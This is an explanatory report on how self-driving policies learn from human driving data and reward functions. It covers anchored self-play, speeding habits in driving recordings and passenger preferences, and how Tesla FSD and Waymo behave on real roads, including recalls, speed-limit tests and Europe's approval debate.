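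Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried this in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). Their simulator was slow, so 140 million steps of training in 200 scenes took five days. In *SPACeR* (2025), Chang, Rangesh and colleagues used SMART, trained on Waymo's full dataset, as the anchor. In the 2024 version of Waymo's realism benchmark, the scores for vehicles are 0.710 for self-play on a task reward alone, 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method and 0.741 for *SPACeR*.

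TerraZero scores 0.740 on the same test with no human driving data, so for vehicles, a detailed reward and varied traffic can apparently replace an anchor to human data. They replace it less well for pedestrians and cyclists, where TerraZero scores 0.688 and *SPACeR* scores 0.729. Pedestrians have fewer lanes and rules to follow, so more of their behaviour probably has to be learned from human data.

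Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving the anchor needs. Their reward is about as short as a reward can be, with 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They cloned anchors from between ten minutes and 30 hours of driving, then trained each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers:

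| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART, imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did no better. The anchored policy caused fewer than half as many collisions as an imitation model trained on 2,500 times more human data. Replayed traffic is a demanding test of driving conventions because recorded drivers never make room for a car that behaves unexpectedly.

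Crashes were also milder with an anchor. Only 2% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23% without an anchor.

Much of the improvement comes from slowing down. The plain self-play policy finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, and the anchored one took 6.4. The reward has no term for speed, but discounting makes an early arrival worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. Since the penalty for a crash is only about as large as the reward for arriving, saving 2.6 seconds would justify a crash risk of roughly one in ten. People don't hurry like that, so the anchor penalizes it. Cornelisse and colleagues also saw the anchored cars keep longer gaps, cut in less and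 give way at junctions.

### What a human anchor leaves unfixed

An anchor cloned from half an hour of ordinary driving contains very little information about emergencies. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though some of those collisions were nearly unavoidable. For rare dangers, the policy depends on its simulated practice and on the reward, whose penalty for a crash is no larger than its bonus for completing a trip. The anchor keeps the policy near human behaviour only in situations where the clone predicts reasonably well what people do, and it doesn't correct the relative size of the penalty and bonus.

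The anchored policies also left the road about twice as often as plain self-play, and more human data in the anchor didn't raise their realism score above 0.725. SMART scored 0.755 on the same measure but collided more often, so driving that looks human is partly separate from driving that avoids crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues don't yet know which properties of the anchor matter most.

Every result in these papers comes from a simulator, and the human drivers in some of the tests were recordings. The policies received the positions of other road users from the simulator or a dataset, so they did not have to find them in camera images. Even moving a policy between simulators can be hard. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly each car responded to its steering and pedals. The team still has to train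 a policy with hidden objects and detection errors before using it in Tartu.

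## Which drivers to copy, and what their data leave out

Half an hour of human driving data was enough to change how a self-play policy drove, so the choice of drivers matters. A policy that learns from recordings how to balance safety, speed and comfort will balance them as the recorded drivers did, copying their patience at crossings but also their speeding and their slow reactions when tired.

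### How often drivers break the rules

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), a research charity linked to an American motoring club, surveyed 2,699 people who had driven in the previous 30 days. In that time, 48% said they had gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, 37% had gone 10 mph over on a residential street, and 28% had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. People tend to under-report such behaviour. For stop signs, the foundation asked only about other people's driving. Of the drivers surveyed, 47% said that others in their neighbourhood always or almost always come to a complete stop, and 18% said that others hardly ever or never do.

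Behaviour cloning depends on how often drivers make a choice in a given situation, which can differ greatly from how many drivers have ever made it. More than half of those who ran a red light did so just once in the 30 days, so recordings of their driving would show them stopping at nearly every red light. Speeding can last for minutes and may take up a large share of any recording.

Roadside counters give a better idea of the share of drivers who speed. In 2024, 43% of cars on British 30 mph roads and 44% on motorways exceeded the limit, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). Only 4% of cars on the 30 mph roads were more than 10 mph over. The counters are on stretches without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras, so the share speeding across the whole road network is probably lower.

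How a policy cloned from these cars would drive depends on how it combines their speeds into one decision. Their average speed was 30 mph, so a policy trained on squared error, which predicts the average, would drive at about the limit. A policy that chose each speed as often as the drivers did would break the limit 43% of the time. The share of cars exceeding the limit was 42% by day and 56% at night, so a policy that copied the car with the median speed would obey the limit by day and break it at night. At five in the morning the share reached 70%, according to Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT*.

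### How recorded drivers score on written measures

Benchmarks measure some of these violations, but not speeding, the most common one. Neither version of the PDM score has a term for the speed limit, so a human who speeds along an empty road loses no points. Only the extended version scores traffic-light compliance. The human drivers' 70.4 on that measure comes from low-scoring scenes, so it is weak evidence of how often people in the dataset ran red lights overall.

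The extended score does not penalize violations that the human also committed, so it can hide bad habits. If the human ran a red light, a cloned policy may do the same and still get full marks, and its developers would not see the problem in either the training loss or the test score.

The human drivers' average of 94.8 on the original version excludes scenes in which they scored below 80. A cutoff like this can change which style of driving remains in a dataset. With the invented values used earlier for the three ways past the delivery van, waiting scores 71, tucking in close 58 and accelerating hard 83, so the cutoff would keep only the driver who accelerated hard.

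Because of the formula's weights, a smooth drive that never comes too close to anyone stays in the dataset only if it covers at least 52% of the distance that the formula treats as safely possible. A drive that breaks a comfort limit must cover at least 92%. The filter does not remove a drive for waiting when the reference planner, PDM-Closed, would have waited too. But if the driver held back for a reason the planner did not take into account, the filter can discard the caution that engineers wanted to learn from people.

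### Choosing and cleaning the demonstrations

The simplest way to get better demonstrations is to choose better drivers. Waymo's large study of cloning used only its own safety drivers, whom a company can train, monitor and replace. Written standards then shape the demonstrations through the training manual and the grounds for dismissal. Professional drivers may also differ from other people in unintended ways. They are paid by the hour and have no appointment to get to, so they may care less about a ten-second delay than a passenger would.

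Rejecting every driver who breaks a rule would discard a lot of good driving. For a substantial proportion of Americans, speeding is the only risky thing they do when driving, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding*. Engineers can instead keep these drivers and correct for the speeding in their data in several ways. The table shows how each would change the average speed on British 30 mph roads, assuming that speeding cars average 34 mph and that those more than 10 mph over the limit average 42 mph.

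| Treatment of the recordings | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Keep every car | 30.0 mph |
| Remove cars more than 10 mph over the limit | 29.5 mph |
| Keep every car, but lower speeding cars to 30 mph | 28.3 mph |
| Remove every speeding car | 27.0 mph |

All four averages are within the speed limit, but the last policy would drive 3 mph slower than the traffic around it. Somebody has to decide whether that is too slow, which is the same decision as setting the weight on progress in a reward function.

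Removing the speeding cars also unintentionally reduces the share of night driving in the data, because a larger proportion of cars speed at night. For example, night recordings might fall from a quarter of the data to a fifth. The policy would then get less training in spotting pedestrians in the dark.

Engineers can filter driving data by outcome, removing the drives that ended badly, without writing detailed rules. This leaves most risky driving in the data, because most of it ends well. Suppose one in 1,000 drivers who pull in just ahead of an oncoming car hits it. Removing the crash leaves 999 recordings in which the manoeuvre worked, and a cloned policy learns it from them. To remove those as well, engineers need a written definition of a near miss, such as a minimum time to collision.

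Engineers can also keep all the data and give rare events more weight. If one example in 10,000 comes from a near miss, giving it 1,000 times the normal weight raises its share of the training loss from 0.01% to about 9%. But the recording needs careful cutting, because if it begins five seconds before the driver brakes, it may also show the tailgating that made the braking necessary. The policy would then learn the tailgating with the same extra weight. Xu and colleagues point out that the value of a scene changes during training, because a policy that has learned to handle it gains little from seeing it again. Engineers who account for this have to keep recalculating the weights, and each change may shift the mix of cautious and hurried driving in the data.

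Selecting which recordings to train on can noticeably change the driving. When Lu and colleagues trained Waymo's combined policy on only the hardest tenth of their recordings, it failed less often on difficult segments but made less progress, probably because the selection included a larger share of scenes in which caution helps.

DriveIRL filtered the labels, not the scenes. It excluded possibly unsafe candidate trajectories before choosing which one to label correct, which cut collisions from 3.6% of simulated scenes to 0.1%. The human drivers were the same in both cases, so the whole reduction came from the written definition of "unsafe".

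Engineers can postpone choosing which drivers to copy by labelling each recording with a style, such as cautious or assertive, and giving the network that label as an extra input. Codevilla and colleagues gave their network a command to turn left in much the same way. After training, an engineer or a passenger can ask for either style. StyleDrive, a driving-style dataset from 2025, has 30,000 scenarios. But to label recordings, someone has to write down the boundary between styles, for example a following gap of a certain number of seconds.

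### How people want to be driven

Even a clean recording of a good driver shows how that person drives, which may not be how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether the two differ, using 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers over parts of it in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they would not recognise it.

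Basu and colleagues measured how defensive each driving style was using features such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and how early the driver braked for a junction. They put the features on a common scale and averaged them. Participants then rated each style in four driving tasks.

On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but only 33% to 54% correctly identified their real style, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but the correlation between that style and their actual one was only 0.40.

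The result is less general than the summary suggests. Six of the 15 participants rated their own style highest, or tied for highest, in every task. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others people on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have. The statistical test also treated each person's choices in different tasks as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

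The simulator did not move, so participants could see hard braking but not feel it, which could have hidden a stronger preference for gentle driving. They could also choose among only four styles, so we can't tell from the study how defensive their ideal car would be. The researchers measured defensiveness by averaging several features with equal weight, which is itself a hand-written score.

Still, the finding fits what people believe about themselves. In the survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 78% of drivers thought they drove more safely than others and 1% thought they drove less safely. Someone who asks for a car that "drives like me" may well mean the safer driver they believe they are. In questionnaires, people have similarly said they want a milder version of their own driving, although respondents can describe only how they think they drive.

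Recording a customer's driving is therefore a poor way to personalise their car. Basu and colleagues suggest learning from other kinds of input, and asking customers to compare pairs of trajectories is an obvious candidate. A single setting for the whole drive might not be enough, because the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven varied with the task.

### People outside the car

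Passengers' preferences do not settle the balance either, since much of the risk falls on people outside the car. Suppose a driver saves 20 seconds by driving a mile of residential street at 36 mph instead of 30, and the extra danger to people on the pavement is as bad as a 30-second delay. If he gives their safety half the weight of his own time, he counts the danger as a 15-second delay and speeds. If he gave it full weight, he would slow down.

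Inverse reinforcement learning would treat that danger as equivalent to 15 seconds. This estimate accurately reflects the driver's preferences, but a planner that used it would leave out half the harm. More data from similar drivers would only make the estimate more precise. Huang, Wu and Lv found that people on the motorway do give others some weight, but the recordings don't show how much weight they should give.

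A passenger might not notice that the car has frightened a cyclist, because passing with half a metre to spare feels as smooth from the back seat as passing with a metre and a half. Written comfort measures have the same bias. The industry standard for comfort concerns vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* notes, so it takes no account of the cyclist's fear.

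Knox and colleagues list those with an interest in how a car drives: passengers, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, the companies that make and run the cars, regulators, and the public bodies that build the roads. The weight each deserves may change with the place and the use of the car. Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves such a group well. Someone writing a reward function by hand can at least include a term for pedestrians' safety and publish its weight, whereas recordings of drivers reflect pedestrians' interests only as far as the drivers cared about them.

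Many drivers seem to want closer checks on self-driving cars than on themselves. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 90% of drivers supported requiring developers of self-driving cars to share safety information and test results before the cars go on public roads, while 47% supported cameras that automatically fine people for driving more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets.

### Reasons that the recording does not contain

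Ordinary recordings contain few crashes and recoveries, which engineers can partly make up for with simulation. A driver's reasons are harder to reconstruct. One driver slows down on a quiet street because a child is standing between two parked cars, and another because she is looking for a house number. The cameras may have recorded the child, but they did not record which address the second driver was looking for. A policy that learns from both drivers may slow down on quiet streets in general, or fail to connect slowing down with the child.

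Some driving behaviour doesn't reflect a choice about safety and speed. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 28% of drivers had typed or sent a message at the wheel in the past 30 days, and 93% rated doing so as very or extremely dangerous. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of drivers must have done something they consider very dangerous. If one of them brakes late because of the phone, the recording includes the late braking but not the reason for it. Behaviour cloning copies the late braking, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a preference for short gaps.

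Drivers also copy each other. Nearly half believe that keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the posted limit, according to AAA Western and Central New York's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*. A policy trained on their driving could learn to match the speed of the cars around it, and would then obey the limit only where other drivers do. Once many cars run the same policy, they would be matching each other's speed, and fewer human drivers would influence it.

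### Driving in another place

A habit that is sensible in one country can be illegal or confusing in another. Many American drivers stop at a red light and then turn right, which is legal in most of the United States but forbidden in much of Europe. A policy cloned from them would learn the manoeuvre as ordinary good driving, with no separate rule that an engineer could switch off for use in Europe.

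A cloned policy can perform worse in a new place even when the traffic rules stay the same. The policy trained by Codevilla, Müller and colleagues completed 88% of its trips in its training town but 64% in a new town in the same simulator. That test did not cover a move between countries, where signs, road markings and other drivers' expectations would also change.

Recordings from several countries help only if the network can distinguish them. OpenScene, a large public dataset, combines driving from the United States, where people drive on the right, with driving from Singapore, where they drive on the left. A map that includes lane directions shows which side to use. A network that gets only camera images has to infer it from signs, markings and other cars. An empty road lacks the last of these cues, and Jeon and colleagues found that their cloned policy left the road more often when they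 removed the surrounding traffic.

Written standards need local adjustment too. *Shift & Drift* raised nuPlan's jerk limit for denser traffic, and the Tartu team had to leave stop signs out of its reward because of the map it used. But in both cases engineers could identify the rule that did not fit. With a cloned policy, they first have to notice that it follows the driving habits of another place, then collect local recordings to correct it.

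Knox and colleagues suggest either writing a separate reward function for each region or giving a single one the region as an input. Cloned policies can also take the region as an input if there are recordings from each place. In simulation, half an hour of human driving was enough to keep a self-play policy close to local driving habits on the roads in Waymo's dataset. If that works elsewhere, adapting a car to a new city might take little new data. But half an hour is unlikely to include an ambulance, a closed road or a police officer directing traffic, and local rules and customs matter in those situations too.

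## What the systems on public roads use, and how they drive

Companies that put self-driving software on public roads publish much less about it than researchers do about theirs. They describe the general design in a talk or a blog post, but usually leave out the loss function, the reward and the criteria for choosing training data. Tesla, Waymo and the British company Wayve say their software learns from human driving, but each combines this learning with something different.

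### Tesla's network

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, works on most roads, and the driver remains legally responsible. Hand-written code used to do much of the planning. Version 12, which Tesla released widely in early 2024, replaced that code on city streets with one end-to-end network. According to the release notes, the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

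Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* describes employees who graded recordings of Tesla owners' driving and were told to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. The graders therefore decided how much patience or smoothness made a drive worth copying. Tesla has not published the grading criteria, so outsiders can't tell how the graders treated, for example, a smooth drive at 10 km/h over the limit.

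Ashok Elluswamy, who directs Tesla's AI work, defended the approach in a conference talk in October 2025. In one of his examples, a car comes to a large puddle and can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually a bad idea, but here the road ahead is clearly empty. He argued that such trade-offs are hard to write in code and that a network can learn what people value from their driving. Abbeel and Ng made a similar argument in 2004. Elluswamy also presented a learned simulator that generates camera images in response to the network's actions, and said it could be used for testing and reinforcement learning. Tesla has not disclosed the reward or how much such training has contributed to the software in customers' cars.

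The fullest official account is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. Tesla gave it to EU governments in April 2026 and published it on 1 September (*Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026). According to the dashboard, the core of FSD is a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving, and in doing so learns to avoid collisions, keep safe distances, obey traffic rules and drive smoothly. For Europe, trained operators drove nearly two million miles to record demonstrations, which Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data.

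Some parts of the system work outside the network's learned driving style. The car's maximum speed depends on the speed limit it detects and on the driver's settings. Tesla counts how often automatic emergency braking activates. A camera monitors the driver, and if they ignore repeated warnings, the car slows to a stop.

The dashboard also has figures on comfort. In North America, cars using FSD accelerated harshly 83% to 95% less often than Teslas that people drove themselves, and exceeded a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² 55% to 75% less often. This may be because Tesla chose smooth drivers to copy, but a cloned policy that averages its demonstrations would also lose some of their sharpest movements. Owners may also choose to use FSD more on easy roads.

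### Waymo's foundation model and critic

In December 2025 Waymo described its driverless taxis' software in the blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The software is centred on a large network called the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of the network quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A slower part, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories for the car.

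Waymo adapts this model for three jobs: driving, simulating traffic and criticising driving. For each job it trains a large "teacher" network, then trains a smaller one to reproduce the teacher's output. The critic searches drives for poor decisions. Waymo generates better alternatives for those scenes, trains the driving network on them and tests the result in simulation, where the critic checks it again. The post also describes reinforcement learning in this loop. In the car, a separate layer checks the proposed trajectories before the car follows them.

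So Waymo combines learning from recordings with learning from a reward, and keeps a final check that does not depend on the network's choice. Waymo doesn't disclose in the post what the critic penalises, how heavily, or whether its standards come from formulas or human raters. In the example of the van in the street, those standards may mostly determine whether the taxi waits when an oncoming car is six seconds away. Waymo's published studies of cloning and fine-tuning show methods the company has tried, but not which of them its taxis use.

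In late 2025, a Waymo product manager told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was making its cars "confidently assertive" because excessively passive cars disrupted busy traffic. Waymo did not say how it made this change, but engineers could use different demonstrations, increase the reward for progress, or adjust a single number such as the α that Baniodeh and colleagues used to choose among trajectories.

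### Wayve's learned driver

Wayve licenses driving software to carmakers. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a real car to follow a lane. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over, so the driver's judgement replaced separate terms for collisions and leaving the road. A year later, *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* described a policy that the team cloned from about 30 hours of human driving and tested on 35 km of unfamiliar city routes.

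Wayve also published *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, the 2021 paper that criticised dividing driving software into stages. The company has since built generative simulators, including GAIA-2 in March 2025, which generates video for several camera views at once, including scenes that are rare or would be dangerous to record. In April 2025 Nissan announced that it would use Wayve's software in its driver assistance from the 2027 financial year.

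None of these papers or announcements gives the training objective or the written limits for the software that Wayve now licenses. A carmaker can also add its own sensors and safety functions, so the same software may drive differently in different cars.

### Traffic rules that the cars broke

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove a feature that let FSD roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's engineers had deliberately programmed this common human habit as a rule. The feature worked only if the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused, and removed it with a software update.

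Rolling through stop signs is harder to remove from a cloned network, because there is no feature to switch off. Isaacson reports that more than 95% of drivers do it, so a network learns to do it from most recordings of stop signs.

A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 Teslas. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had found that FSD could go straight from a turning lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign, or respond poorly to a change in the speed limit. The recall came about a year before the general release of version 12, so FSD broke traffic rules before one network took over planning.

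In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after collecting 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving (FSD), including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports described cars running red lights and entering the wrong side of the road. By December NHTSA had at least 80 reports. The inquiry was still open in June 2026, according to a letter to ministers from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels. The letter also listed a second open investigation, into whether FSD fails to warn drivers when its cameras don't have a clear view.

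Human demonstrations may explain some of the cars' mistakes at red lights, since many people drive through a light that has just changed, but probably not all of them. Some complaints to NHTSA described cars that stopped at a red light and then set off before it turned green, which people seldom do on purpose, or that displayed the wrong colour to the driver, which suggests an error of perception.

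Waymo had a similar problem with a rule that is easy to write down. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because its software could stop or slow for such a bus and then drive past. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo has not disclosed whether the learned network, the separate check or the detection of the bus's signals was at fault.

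### How FSD chooses its speed

In the United States, FSD has five driving modes, from Sloth, which can stay below the speed limit, to Mad Max, which exceeds it most aggressively. Just Auto reports that European cars instead have two settings, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed. Speed Offset lets the car exceed the limit by a margin the driver chooses, according to *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (newmobility.news, 2026). Contextual Max Speed appears to be the function for which Tesla requested an exemption from European rules, so that FSD could match surrounding traffic even when this meant exceeding the limit it had detected.

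So FSD can speed because the driver has asked it to, or because other drivers are speeding. It may also speed because it has the wrong speed limit. The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be found evidence of this when it tested a new Tesla Model 3 over about 400 km in and around Brussels, during three days in July 2026.

The testers set Speed Offset to zero, switched Contextual Max Speed off and used the Standard mode. The table gives the results for streets with low limits, as reported in Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*:

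| Limit | Stretches tested | Stretches where FSD exceeded it | Mean of the peak speeds on those stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 29 | 16 | 44 km/h |
| 20 km/h, residential zones | 12 | 5 | about 26 km/h |

The 44 km/h figure is the mean of the highest speeds the car reached on each of the 16 stretches where it broke the limit. A car that reaches 44 km/h between two junctions may average much less. Several news outlets reported the figure as the car's average speed, as did the group's own summary, Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The summary adds that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30, which applies only if the car hits someone at its peak speed.

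Even with the right definition, 14 km/h over the limit is a lot on a street with pedestrians. Judging by its display, the Tesla was probably using the wrong limit. In many cases it read the 30 km/h sign and briefly showed that limit, then showed 50 and chose its speed accordingly. It showed a wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches. The signs were apparently not the problem, because an ordinary sign reader in a Citroën C3 gave the correct limit throughout the same stretches, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*.

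This makes the test poor evidence that FSD had copied speeding from people. A car that drives at 44 when its software has the limit as 50 is obeying the wrong limit. The map may have contained an old value, or the software may have failed to apply a zone sign to more than one street. Copied speeding could still have contributed, but checking this would require comparing streets where the car showed the correct limit, and there were only about three.

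FSD also does not seem to have always driven up to the limit it displayed. It showed a wrong limit on about 26 stretches but exceeded 30 km/h on only 16, so it stayed at or below 30 on at least ten of them. Traffic explains some of those cases but not all, because FSD also stayed within the limit in about 40% of the clearly marked zones it drove through in free-flowing traffic. On some of those streets, it may have kept to the limit because the network had learned from people to slow down on narrow roads.

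The test was small, with one car in dry weather. The team made 59 runs, driving some stretches several times, and scored each stretch by the highest speed the car reached there. Repeated runs therefore gave the car more chances to break the limit. Johanna.be also campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, but others can check some of the incidents in its published videos.

### Polite to people, unreliable with rules

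Johanna.be also tested FSD on six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and Belgian law forbids drivers from overtaking cyclists. FSD didn't display the correct limit on any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the human driver had to stop some of the attempts. But it was generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them when it didn't have to.

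Tesla's own tests have a similar pattern. Between June and November 2025, its trained drivers repeatedly took FSD along fixed routes in six European cities. Each meeting with a junction, crossing or sign counted as one test, and FSD failed if the driver had to intervene for safety or to prevent a violation. Some of the results:

| Situation | Tests | Failures | Tests per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
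| Giving way at a cycle lane | 7,108 | 10 | 711 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 295 |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 40 |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 14 |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 14 |

FSD did much better at giving way to people than at obeying signs and lane markings. This is roughly what one would expect from a network trained on human driving, since people nearly always brake for a pedestrian, but many roll through stop signs, and bus lane rules vary by city and time of day. However, Tesla does not explain the failures, and misreading signs would also cause them.

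Tesla says the overall pass rate was above 99%, with no safety-critical events. The published failures and run lengths add up to about 2,270 failures in 22,900 km, or one every 10 km. The true number of interventions is probably lower, because one mistake at a junction with traffic lights may count in two categories. Tesla also chose difficult routes. Still, a car could pass 99% of such tests and need its supervisor on most trips.

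The University of Queensland (2026) reported a similar impression from a 100-day road test in Australia. FSD often drove with a precision that a person would struggle to match, but it had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools. It also weaved almost every time it approached one small bridge.

### Tesla's study of speed

Tesla released its own evidence on speeding along with the dashboard in September 2026. The company says FSD travels at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98% of the time, based on an analysis of 708 randomly chosen moments of driving by its European test fleet. Tesla excluded moments in slow traffic, and in 12 of the remaining 680 its car was driving faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

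The study included only moments when FSD had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. It therefore shows how the car's speed compares with other traffic when the car is speeding, but not how often FSD speeds or how fast it goes on an empty street.

The comparison also includes vehicles behind the Tesla. Suppose FSD drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone with one car following. That car can't go faster without overtaking, so it also drives at about 44 km/h, and the sample counts as matching traffic even though the Tesla set the pace.

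Tesla and Johanna.be could both be right, because Tesla compared its cars with other drivers, many of whom speed, while Johanna.be compared one car with the legal limit. Tesla defends exceeding the detected limit by arguing that this limit is sometimes too low, and that driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic is dangerous. That is a good reason to allow some flexibility on a motorway where the software has picked up the limit for an exit ramp, but a much weaker one on a residential street, where pedestrians are most at risk from extra speed.

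### The decision in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 RDW test runs and a comparison between test cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it. RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver must always be in control. RDW granted the approval under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which allows exceptions for new technology that existing rules don't fit. Other EU countries can recognise such an approval, and the member states can vote to extend it to the whole EU.

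Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports that ETSC asked governments to wait for an open debate and safety evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC objected that drivers can set the system to break the speed limit, and asked how RDW had assessed whether people would rely on it too much after months of ordinary use. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC also said it had found no convincing evidence that such systems make cars safer than emergency braking and lane-keeping functions already do.

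Governments disagreed mainly about speed. In June, a spokesperson for Sweden's Transport Administration expected the country to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function, though the agency that casts the vote was still assessing the matter (Claims Journal, 2026). France refused to recognise the approval in July. Its transport minister complained that FSD exceeded the limit on its own, by up to 20 km/h on a 50 km/h road, according to Lautier's *Le FSD de Tesla éviterait trois accidents sur quatre !*. Denmark and Estonia accepted the system because the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. The Flemish transport ministry made the same argument in response to the Belgian test, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). That argument is weaker when the car displays a limit of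 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

Tesla had given 6 October as a possible date for the EU vote, but no vote was scheduled for that day. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, reported that the committee's draft agenda set aside 25 minutes for further discussion and that December was the earliest chance for a decision. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in early October, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. By late November, Italy's support had brought the count to 12 countries, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. On 1 December the decision was still open, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.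 Tesla had by then renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Crash records

Tesla says that its cars in Europe are 4.1 times less likely to crash with FSD than when people drive them. The figure is based on 12 collisions in about 100 million km with FSD between April and August 2026, and 627 in the much larger distance that owners drove themselves. With only 12 collisions, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. Even a factor of 2 would be an advantage for FSD, if the two kinds of driving were otherwise alike.

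Tesla acknowledges that its large fleet comparisons don't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. All of these may affect whether an owner switches FSD on, so the drives with and without it probably weren't comparable. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Its North American figures do separate types of road, and show 40% to 69% fewer serious collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Norway's road authority objected that such statistics are "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident records, according to newmobility.news.

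Tesla also reports that its European test fleet drove about a million miles using FSD with no collision that was FSD's fault. Its trained operators drove nearly two million miles by hand for the Golden Manual recordings and had no collisions. These distances are too short to show which is safer.

In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) used American crash reports to count 236 crashes that happened in July 2026 in Teslas using driver assistance, four of them fatal. The total includes crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, as well as FSD. We can't calculate a crash rate without the distance driven, and the total would rise if more people used the software, even if the software were improving.

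Waymo's evidence is stronger. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars were involved in 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist. The 85% figure is imprecise because such crashes are rare. Waymo later reported 91% fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they published their method, and the cars had no human driver on board to prevent mistakes.

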